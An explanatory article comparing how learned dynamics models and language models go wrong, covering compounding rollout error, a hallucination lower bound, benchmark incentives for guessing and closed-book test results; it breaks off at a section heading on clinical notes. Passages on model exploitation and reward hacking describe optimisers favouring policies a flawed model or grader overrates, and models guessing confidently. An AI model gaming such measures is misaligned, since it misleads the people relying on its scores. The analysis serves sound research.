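# How the errors of learned dynamics models differ from language model confabulation

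## The claim and the two kinds of model

A learned dynamics model is a program that learns from recorded data how a system changes. It takes the current state of a robot's surroundings, the atmosphere or a patient, often along with a possible action, and predicts the next state. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learns to predict the next piece of text. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which most writers call hallucinations. Some researchers and companies argue that dynamics models are more trustworthy and a safer basis for AI that acts in hospitals and factories.

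### Who makes the claim

The most explicit version of the claim comes from healthcare. In December 2025, Nabla, which sells an AI assistant that drafts clinical notes, announced an exclusive partnership with Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), computer scientist Yann LeCun's new company. AMI builds "world models", its name for dynamics models that an AI system can use to plan. In the press release, Nabla (2025) listed hallucinations and "non-deterministic reasoning" among the structural constraints of language models. It said world models would enable "Deterministic, auditable decision-making" and open a path to regulatory approval for software that acts on its own. Nabla expects the two kinds of model to work together. Three months later, Nabla's founders, Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026), repeated the promise in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* as "Safe, deterministic, auditable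 decision-making". Neither text provides measurements to support the promise.

LeCun was a founding investor in Nabla, and Nabla's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, left that post to run AMI. The claim may still be true, but because of these ties, the evidence for it has to come from outside the two companies.

LeCun bases his own case on planning. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts what state would result from an imagined action in the current state of the world. An agent with such a model can predict the results of many sequences of actions, compare them, and carry out the best sequence. LeCun holds that language models cannot do this because they emit an answer without searching for it. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview that identifies AMI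 as a portfolio company of the investor Zetta, he told Gamble that foreseeing consequences is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". In one of his examples, a planner with a good predictive model of a patient could choose a sequence of treatments to control the patient's blood sugar.

The argument depends heavily on that "if", because it gives a reason why an agent needs predictions but no reason to think that any particular learned model's predictions are right. AMI Labs describes agents that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". If such a guardrail checks the predicted consequences, it will let a dangerous plan through whenever the model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome.

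AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In June 2026 the company's home page listed its aims, among them systems that are "controllable and safe", but no product or test result. In September Begeek's *World models* (2026) described the whole sector as so silent about its products that some partners and suppliers did not know exactly what the start-ups were planning.

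In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm received a single picture of the desired result and had to work out the movements itself. With a planner that first set intermediate goals, the arm succeeded in 70% of attempts to pick up and place a cup and 60% with a box, over ten pairs of start and goal. A planner without intermediate goals failed every time. *H-JEPA* (2026) extends the idea to a model that learns several levels of abstraction together, and reports better planning with a fraction of the computation. French Tech Journal, a site that follows AMI, credits the company with both results, though its summaries are not always accurate. These results measure whether a robot reaches a goal, so they are real progress in robotics but only indirect evidence about clinical decisions.

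### How each model produces its output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

Suppose a user asks a language model for the birthday of a village schoolteacher whom the training text mentions twice, never with a date. The model has learned that questions of this form lead to a date, so it assigns nearly all the probability to dates, but it has learned nothing that favours the right one. The sampled answer might be 14 March, in a sentence as fluent as one about Einstein, and 2 September if the user asks again. This is a confabulation, meaning a fluent, false and arbitrary statement that may change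 when the question is repeated. "Hallucination" is a broader term that writers use for plausible but false output from both kinds of model.

Now take a ball on a table. Its state is its position and its speed. The action is a push, and a policy is any rule that chooses the push in each state ("push gently if the ball is near the edge"). A dynamics model is a function *f* that takes a state *s* and an action *a* and returns a predicted next state:

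ŝ₁ = *f*(s₀, a₀), then ŝ₂ = *f*(ŝ₁, a₁), then ŝ₃ = *f*(ŝ₂, a₂), and so on.

Only the initial state, s₀, comes from the world. Every later input is the model's own previous prediction, marked with a hat, and the resulting chain of predicted states is called a rollout.

Suppose someone pushes the ball to 1 metre per second. The ball loses 10% of its speed every tenth of a second, but the model has learned 8%. After one step, the model predicts a speed of 0.92 metres per second, when the true speed is 0.90. This gap of 0.02 is the one-step error. It is small, but the rollout carries it forward, and after one second the model places the ball almost 6 centimetres too far along. The real ball stops 1 metre from where it started, while the model predicts 1.25 metres. If the table ends at 1.1 metres, the model wrongly predicts that the ball will fall off. This growth in error along the rollout is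 called compounding error, and mathematicians have worked out how fast it can grow.

The model learned its 8% from recordings. If those recordings showed only a bare wooden table, its training data covers bare wood well but includes no tablecloths. A cloth puts the ball out of distribution, meaning in conditions unlike the training data, but the model will still return a position and a speed in the usual format. The schoolteacher's birthday is a similar gap in training text.

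Working systems follow the same scheme with far larger states. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of robot models from Meta. A separate network, which is kept unchanged, turns camera images into a grid of numbers. The dynamics model takes the recent grids, the robot's joint or gripper readings and its actions, and predicts the next grid in one pass, with no random draw. To limit compounding error, the team trains the model both on predictions that start from real frames and on rollouts, with each contributing half of the training penalty. In a rollout, the model receives only the first few real frames and the full list of actions, and has to continue from its own outputs. This training makes the model more robust to its own errors, but it can only cover situations in the recordings.

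### Pixels, internal states and medical codes

"World model" has no settled meaning. LeCun calls it a buzzword, and Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs, counts it among the "most overloaded terms in AI", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Li describes such models as learning the structure of space and time, including how light falls and how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, distinguishes modelling the real world from LeCun's further aim of envisaging its possible future states. From here on, a world model is a learned dynamics model used to generate futures for planning, training or testing.

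Even in that narrower sense, models differ in what they predict, which affects how their errors look. Some generate images, such as World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which produces up to a minute of video from one or more pictures. It is autoregressive, so it generates what comes next from what came before, as a language model does. Anyone watching the video can spot an error such as a vanishing cup. LeCun argues that the drawback of this approach is that most pixels are unpredictable. A pen balanced on a hand will certainly fall when someone lets go of it, but no model can predict in which direction. He blames a decade of failed work on trying to predict such details.

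His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), to which RoboJEPA belongs. A JEPA model predicts a compact internal state, or latent state, and training encourages that state to omit whatever is unpredictable. This makes planning much faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, gives about 16 seconds per action for one JEPA robot model, against about four minutes for a comparable planner that generates pixels. But the same survey notes that the output is a list of numbers that nobody can read directly. A subtler problem is that a model can predict its own internal state very accurately because that state leaves out whatever is hard to predict. Whether the omitted details matter depends on the task, just as the direction of the pen matters only when there is a full glass beside it.

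Models in medicine mostly use hospital records rather than pixels or internal states of this kind. A hospital record is a list of coded events, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, or a laboratory value within some range. A patient forecaster can learn to predict the next code, then generate a possible future for the patient one code at a time. Several forecasters do this the way a language model does, treating each code as a token and drawing the next at random. Many of them treat a prescription as another event to predict, so they forecast what doctors will probably do rather than what would follow if doctors did something else. Such a model is not action-conditioned, because it does not take an action as input and predict the consequence. Nabla's contrast between probabilistic language models and deterministic world models does not hold for forecasters that draw codes at random.

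### Whether the two kinds are really distinct

In the draft opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that every language model is already a very restricted world model. Dubois defines a world model by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a starting distribution. A language model fits this definition because its states are all possible sequences of tokens, its only action is to choose a token, and its transition rule appends that token to the text. The trained network supplies the policy for choosing tokens. On this view, LeCun's architecture sits at the far end of a continuous range, and researchers can reach it by relaxing the restrictions one at a time.

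The embedding is correct, but it is of little use for understanding errors. Appending a token to a text cannot introduce an error, so under this definition a language model has a one-step error of zero. The false birthday is a mismatch between the text and the world, and the formalism does not represent the world. A dynamics model's errors are in the transition rule itself, and an engineer can find them by comparing its predictions with the ball's actual motion.

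Dubois has a stronger argument, about what language models learn internally. Researchers trained a small network called OthelloGPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then read the whole board from its internal activations with over 99% accuracy. So a model that handles only tokens can still track a state, and LeCun's complaint that such systems predict tokens and not states applies more to their inputs and outputs than to what they represent internally. But Othello is a favourable case because its rules determine the board once the moves are known, whereas nothing in the surrounding text determines a stranger's birthday. One might expect both kinds of model to do well where regularities determine the answer and badly where they don't, in which case the type of fact would matter as much as the type of model.

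Dubois and LeCun agree that planning over long stretches of physical action needs models that predict the effects of actions. Dubois adds that the data for these models are scarce, with roughly a billion recorded transitions compared with about ten trillion tokens of internet text. For Meta's robot models, Zholus and colleagues pooled 23 public datasets from 12 robot platforms and ended up with only 6,692 hours of video that had matching actions. Scarce data cover fewer situations, so there are more in which a dynamics model can be wrong.

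### Deterministic, auditable, accurate

Nabla's phrase joins two properties and invites the reader to infer a third. They are separate.

A deterministic model returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. Whether a model is deterministic has little to do with whether it predicts text or physical states. A language model can be set to always choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Apart from small numerical variations in the hardware, it will then give the schoolteacher's birthday as 14 March every time, and the date will still be false. Some dynamics models, meanwhile, are probabilistic by design. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version of LeCun's architecture that predicts a distribution over possible states, on the ground that the existing deterministic versions do not represent their uncertainty.

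Suppose the pen falls to the left six times in ten and to the right four times, and that the direction matters enough to stay in the model's state. A deterministic model must give one answer. If its training penalises absolute error, as RoboJEPA's does, its best answer is always "left", with no sign that the pen sometimes falls to the right. Asking a language model the same question several times can expose a confabulation because the answers vary, but this test doesn't work on a deterministic model. The model of the ball, for example, will give 1.25 metres on every run.

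A decision is auditable to the extent that an inspector can reconstruct it afterwards. Determinism helps, since an investigator who has kept the inputs and the model can replay the decision exactly. The decision is harder to interpret when the prediction behind it is a grid of internal numbers. Zholus and colleagues use a decoder to turn theirs back into pictures, but the decoder is also a learned model and can introduce its own errors. *LpWM* (2026), on which LeCun is a corresponding author, tries to make the numbers easier to interpret by forcing most of them to zero. If that approach works, it would support the "auditable" half of the phrase. It would not show that the prediction is true, since a complete, legible and repeatable log can still record the ball going over an edge that it never reached.

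Safety engineers also need grounds for confidence that a system will stay within safe limits, which Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes from predicting what is likely. A driving model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. But the engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility drops during a particular journey, or when a sensor degrades, and a model that has learned only correlations may get that wrong. Zou is developing an alternative kind of model and so has an interest in showing that current ones fall short, but the distinction between correlation and intervention is standard in statistics.

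### Four questions that evidence can answer

"More trustworthy" is too vague to test. It breaks down into four questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

1. How often is the model wrong? Rates are hard to compare across the two kinds, because one produces false dates and the other produces distances in centimetres that grow with the length of the rollout. The fairest comparisons set both to predict the same thing, over the same period.

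2. Does the error show? A reader can look up a famous person's birthday, and anyone can wait two seconds to see where the ball stops. A false forecast for a patient may take years to come to light. If the forecast was about a treatment that the patient never received, it is a counterfactual prediction, and no later observation of that patient can confirm or refute it. Past records offer only partial help because of confounding: doctors give the stronger drug to the sicker patients, so the drug can appear to cause the deaths.

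3. Does the model signal it? A useful model gives some warning when it is likely to be wrong. The standard here is calibration, which means that events to which the model assigns a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A model that returns a single deterministic answer has no such number to check, unless its builders add one.

4. Does accuracy survive when someone optimises against the model? A planner searches through a great many actions for the one with the best predicted result. Suppose no recorded push exceeded 2 metres per second, and that for harder pushes the model happens to predict a ball that shoots to the edge of the table and stops dead. A planner that wants the ball at the edge quickly will settle on that push, since no real push scores as well, and the ball will end up on the floor. This is model exploitation: the search favours a policy because the model is wrong about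 it. A model with a tiny average error can fail badly here, because the search does not sample average cases. Language models meet the same problem when developers use one to grade another system's answers, and training then rewards whatever the grader overrates.

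## Proofs about how errors arise, grow and mislead planners

Mathematics partly answers some of these questions. A theorem covers every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet, so it could reveal a difference between the two kinds of model that no engineering would remove. The main theorems on language models concern where false statements come from, while those on dynamics models concern how errors grow and how planners act on them.

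### Where false statements come from

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares writing a true statement with judging whether a finished statement is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that writes only true statements has implicitly rejected all the false ones. The rate of mistakes in judging therefore sets a lower bound on the rate of mistakes in writing. This bound applies to a base model, which has learned to imitate text but has had no further training as an assistant. The paper assumes that the training text contains no errors, so bad data cannot be the cause of the mistakes.

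Take a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. The judging task mixes valid statements from the training text with an equal share of errors, picked evenly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge, since it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid if that probability is above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. If *m* is the share of cases that this judge gets wrong, then

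error rate of the language model ≥ 2*m* − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero because, while a gap remains, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would improve the model's fit to the text.

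The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge mistakes false statements for valid ones, and the model generates each of them fairly often because its probability exceeds 1/E. Below it, a calibrated model generates statements about as often as the training text contains them. But each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/E, so valid statements below the threshold make up at most V/E of the output, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be false.

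A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If the training text always gives a date but contains no information about this particular birthday, the judge does no better than chance, so *m* approaches one half and the floor approaches 100%. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so *m* is close to zero and there is no floor. The same model can therefore spell "March" correctly while making up the day of the month.

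To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The errors need not fall on those facts, but their number helps estimate how many similar facts never appear at all. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the species in a catch appear only once, many other species probably remain uncaught. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts corrections, the largest being (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the corrections lower the guaranteed error rate from 20% to under 8% with a million examples, and to 18% with a hundred million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved an earlier version that didn't include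 prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

Errors can come from missing facts, but also from a model too weak to represent a pattern in the data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it cannot distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it is wrong at least half the time. Better models can fix this kind of error, but not errors caused by missing facts, such as an unrecorded birthday.

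The theorem already counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so letting a model abstain does not remove the floor on errors. A model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated in this weak sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, so by their theorem it must have a large δ. A large δ is compatible with calibration as a standard of trustworthiness, because δ compares the model's output with the training text, where people who write about a birthday usually know it. An assistant that admits ignorance departs from that text, but the confidence it expresses can still match how often it is right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.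 Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which benefits from that conclusion, though anyone can check the proof.

Language models still guess after they have been trained as assistants, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks that developers use to compare them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess at a schoolteacher's birthday has one chance in 365 of scoring, so guessing raises the expected score however unsure the model is. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a penalty for errors in each question. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so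 a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering and 0 by abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four models from 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. They added a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and helped the other three. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. The models guessed too much even when the prompt stated the penalty, so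 the incentive at the moment of answering can't be the whole explanation. They may have done so because their training had rewarded guessing.

### Whether errors must multiply with length

These theorems treat an answer as a single unit, whereas LeCun's best-known objection to language models concerns the answer's length. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides defined *e* as the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors", and LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in the slides.

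Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues open their reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) with the usual example. If *e* is 1%, the formula gives a 100-token answer a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, or about 37%, and a 1,000-token answer a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Language models write coherent multi-page texts, so either *e* is far smaller than 1% or the chance of a correct answer doesn't fall exponentially with length.

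The formula holds only if every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and no error can be recovered from. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Equal risk is the easiest assumption to reject. In "The teacher was born on 14 March", grammar settles most of the words, and only the day and the month can go badly wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. They propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest:

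P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *k* is the number of key tokens. If an answer of 1,000 tokens turns on 20 decisions, each with a 1% risk, and the other tokens are safe, it is correct about 82% of the time. If *k* stops growing as the text gets longer, so does the risk. But slow growth of *k* is a hypothesis, and Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has measured all three quantities together on one benchmark. It also depends on the task. In a list of a thousand birthdays the number of decisions grows in step with the length, and the exponential decay returns.

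Errors are also not independent. After a wrong key token, later tokens tend to fit the mistake. At a given error rate, this clustering leaves more answers entirely correct, because the errors fall in fewer answers. It also makes the errors harder to spot, since an answer that goes wrong early continues smoothly and consistently from a false premise.

The ability to recover from errors matters most in long outputs. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a note hosted at Stanford, sets out to test a model in which the text moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of returning at each step. If the chance of leaving the track is 1% per step and the chance of returning is 10%, the share of steps on track levels off at about 91%, however long the text runs. Whether a return counts as success depends on what the text is for. A proof can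 still be valid if the mathematician crosses out a slip and carries on, but a discharge letter that contains a false sentence is still false even if the rest is correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) examines how fast quality falls over long outputs, assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which fits the letter much better than the proof.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) traces snowballing errors mainly to autoregressive generation. A rollout is autoregressive too, so LeCun's argument also applies to the planner he described in his Brown University lecture, with the same caveats about independence and recovery.

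### How error grows along a rollout

A dynamics model's predicted position is rarely exactly right, so it is more useful to measure how far the predicted state is from the true one. Let *d*ₖ be this distance after *k* steps. Two assumptions are enough to bound it. The first is that the model's one-step error is at most ε at every state the rollout visits. The second is that if two copies of the real system start a distance *d* apart and receive the same action, they are at most L × *d* apart one step later.

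Now imagine starting the real system from the model's mistaken state. The model's next prediction differs from what this imaginary system does by at most ε. The imaginary system, in turn, differs from the actual one by at most L × *d*ₖ. Adding the two gaps gives

*d*ₖ₊₁ ≤ ε + L × *d*ₖ.

The rollout starts from a true state, so *d*₀ is zero. After one step the error is at most ε, after two steps ε + Lε, and after *k* steps

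*d*ₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

The outcome depends heavily on whether L is below or above 1.

| L | Largest error after 50 steps (ε = 0.01) | Steps before the bound passes 1 (ε = 0.01) | The same with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | never | never |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 25 | 48 |

The speed of the ball on the table belongs in the top row. Friction removes 10% of any error in speed at each step, so old errors fade as new ones arrive. The ball's position is closer to the middle row, because nothing shrinks an error in position. A pen balanced on its tip belongs in the bottom row, because a slightly larger lean soon becomes a much larger one. Better training can't extend predictions much for unstable systems like this, since making the model ten times as accurate adds only 23 steps, compared with 900 in the middle row.

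The formula gives an upper bound, and real errors often stay well below it. The ball's model starts with a one-step error of 0.02 metres per second, which gives a bound of 0.2. Its error in speed peaks at about 0.09 after a little over a second, then shrinks as the ball slows. Only comparing a model's predictions with recorded outcomes can show how close its errors come to the bound.

The assumption about ε has to hold at the states that the rollout visits, some of which may never occur in the real system. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, call these "fake" inputs, for which training has not prepared the model. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, state the same bound with L as the stretching factor of the learned model instead of the real system. In that version, the assumption about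 ε only has to hold at true states, where engineers can measure the error on test recordings. L then becomes the difficulty, because a network may stretch differences far more in regions that its training data did not cover.

A new observation replaces the predicted state with a measured one, so *d* drops to the sensor's error. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, a robot that has a perfect sensor and observes every five steps accumulates an error of at most 0.06 between observations, compared with 11.6 over fifty steps without observing. Song and colleagues' robot controller plans a whole sequence of actions but carries out only the first before observing again. This keeps the robot's estimate of the current state accurate, but it doesn't correct the predictions for the later steps of each plan, which still influence the choice of the first action. It also can't undo harm that an action has already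 done. Someone who has to choose a treatment today based on a five-year forecast can't get a new observation in time.

A search result or the output of a program can have a similar effect on a language model, although the earlier false text usually stays in its input. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models the influence of earlier errors on later ones with almost the same algebra. The chance of failure at each step is a fixed baseline plus *c* times the sum of the chances of failure at all earlier steps. The chance of failure at step *t* is then roughly the baseline times (1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹, so any *c* above zero has the same effect as an L above 1. The paper presents this as a qualitative picture and doesn't estimate *c* from data.

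Engineers can also avoid feeding a model's predictions back into it. Asadi and colleagues train separate functions to predict one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, each starting from the real initial state. In their bound on the error in total reward over *H* steps, this reduces the main coefficient from *H*(*H* − 1)/2 to *H* − 1, or from 28 to 7 for eight steps. Song and colleagues predict the whole sequence in one pass. With either method, the real system can still amplify errors in the measured starting state. If L is 1.1, fifty steps can magnify a small sensor error about 117 times, whichever model makes the prediction.

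### When a planner prefers the wrong policy

Model errors do no harm if they leave a planner's choice unchanged, but even a small error can change it. Suppose a ball earns one point for every step it stays on the table and nothing after it falls. A steady push never knocks it off, and a careless push does so 1% of the time. If a learned model swaps these probabilities, each is off by only one percentage point, but a planner that relies on the model will choose the careless push every time.

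The loss from this mistake grows with how far ahead the planner looks. Planners commonly discount future rewards, counting a point *k* steps away as γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. The effective horizon is *h* = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. It is also the largest discounted total possible at one point per step. With a horizon of 11, always using the steady push is worth 11 points and always using the careless one is worth 10. With a horizon of 101, they are worth 101 and 50.5, so an error of one percentage point in the model's probabilities halves the total.

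*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, uses a pair of this kind to show that its bounds are tight. The paper builds on the simulation lemma, a standard result that converts errors about the next state into errors about total reward. Let *p* be the worst-case model error, meaning the largest share of probability, over all states and actions, that the model puts on the wrong next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the sharpest version of the lemma limits the gap between the predicted and the true value of any policy to

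*h*(*h* − 1)*p* / (1 + (*h* − 1)*p*).

For short horizons this grows roughly with the square of *h*, because a longer horizon brings more chances of error and more reward to lose after each error.

The lemma bounds the error in a policy's predicted value, but the paper argues that ranking policies correctly matters more for safety. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in reality but a lower value in the model. Exploitability is therefore a property of the model and the task, even if no planner has found such a pair of policies.

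By that definition, almost every imperfect model is exploitable. A policy is a set of probabilities, one for each action in each state. For any policy, there is a direction of adjustment to these probabilities that raises the real reward fastest, and one that raises the predicted reward fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some adjustment raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one, and the policies just before and just after it form a reversed pair. The paper then proves that if the directions are the same throughout even a small region of policies, the model ranks all policies correctly. This follows because total reward is a ratio of polynomials in the probabilities, so agreement in one region extends to all policies.

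A model can therefore avoid this problem only by rating all policies as equally good, which makes it useless for planning, or by ranking them all correctly. A model can rank policies correctly even when its dynamics are wrong. One example in the paper blends the true dynamics with 30% random noise, which distorts nearly every transition probability but preserves the ranking for the family of policies tested. Restricting a planner to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, doesn't remove the problem, because the action probabilities can still vary slightly.

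The argument fails if the planner has to choose from a short fixed list. Mathematicians had already proved a related result about reward hacking, in which an optimiser scores well on a flawed measure of success. They showed that for any finite list of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, some imperfect measure causes no reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for dynamics models. A short list still has a practical advantage, since engineers can try each policy in reality.

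Because exact agreement is too much to ask, the paper also defines a tolerance τ. A reversal counts only if reality and the model each prefer their own favourite by more than τ. No such reversal can occur while the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ × [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/*p*)].

The paper calls this the safe horizon. With a tolerance of 1, it simplifies to 1 + 1/√*p*. A worst-case error *p* of 0.01 allows 11 steps, the point at which the steady and careless pushes differ by exactly one point. An error of 0.0001 allows 101 steps, so planning roughly ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

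That relationship between accuracy and safe horizon depends partly on the fixed tolerance of one point, which is 9% of the achievable total at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If a designer instead accepts reversals worth up to a tenth of the achievable total at any horizon, the same lemma allows about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 for 0.0001, so the safe horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

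The theorems are also limited to systems with a finite number of states and actions, while a robot's joints move continuously. They prove that a reversed pair exists, but the two policies may differ by a trivial amount. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. Testing whether a search finds a damaging reversal requires experiments in which a policy is trained inside the model.

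The most serious limit is that *p* is a worst case over every state and action. A model could be perfect in a million situations and completely wrong in one, and its guaranteed horizon at a tolerance of 1 would be two steps. An average over test recordings cannot rule out such a case. *p* also penalizes deterministic models heavily. If a pen falls to the left six times in ten and the model always predicts "left", *p* is at least 0.4 and the guarantee covers fewer than three steps. If the real system is deterministic too, any wrong prediction counts as completely wrong, whether the predicted ball is a millimetre or a metre from the real one. The rollout bound is more informative for deterministic models because it measures distance.

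### What the theorems imply about safety

The theorem on language models sets a minimum rate of error for a calibrated base model on facts without a pattern. The rollout bound and the simulation lemma set maximums on a dynamics model's error, but applying them requires knowing ε and L, or *p*. Citing the theorem as proof that language models fail and the other two results as proof that dynamics models are safe would be misleading, because the theorem guarantees some error, while the maximums give no assurance unless those values are known.

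The minimum is also not specific to text. Kalai and colleagues assume only a probability distribution over a finite set of outputs and a division of those outputs into valid and invalid. A model that forecasts patients' futures by sampling medical codes could fit that description, although it is harder to decide which futures are invalid than which birthdays are. If one patient's reaction to a drug follows no pattern in the records, the forecaster is in the same position as a chatbot asked for a birthday missing from its training data.

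Dynamics models have an advantage because physical systems have more patterns to learn. One law of friction covers every ball on the table, but no such law predicts people's birthdays. If engineers know a process well enough to bound ε throughout its operating range, and disturbances die out, the rollout bound is a real safety argument. The theorems offer nothing comparable for a chatbot's factual claims. Some industrial processes may meet these conditions, but it is much harder to see how anyone could establish a worst-case ε for a human body.

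Language models also have an advantage, because they can already output "I don't know". The plain dynamics model *f* has no such output unless its builders add one. The negative scores in Kalai and colleagues' test show how poorly language models used this option in 2025.

Optimisation can make results worse with both learned dynamics models and language models. The exploitability theorem also covers flawed reward functions. Dubois's description of a language model as a policy for choosing tokens did little to explain false birthdays, but it fits the theorem's premises if the text has a maximum length. The dynamics are then known exactly, and the part that can be wrong is the learned grader that scores the text. Unless that grader ranks every policy correctly or scores them all the same, some change to the language model will raise its score but make its answers worse.

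## Experiments on language model confabulation

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers base models, but most people use assistants. Only experiments can show how often assistants confabulate, and why.

### How often the newest models are wrong

In a closed-book test, a model answers factual questions without looking anything up. One of the largest is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. It covers law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

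Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score is 46, so it must get about 22% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. When it doesn't give a right answer, it gives a wrong one 11% of the time. These two figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or only partly answers 37%. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

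The benchmark had 6,000 questions when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, and the best models scored slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 54 understates a year's progress.

Developers can shift the balance between wrong answers and refusals from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

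Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described 38.8% of the people and things in the test correctly. Llama described about 30% incorrectly and declined the rest, while Gemma described about 59% incorrectly and almost never declined. Declining also has a drawback, since GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 left about half the questions in the same test unanswered.

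### Errors in clinical notes

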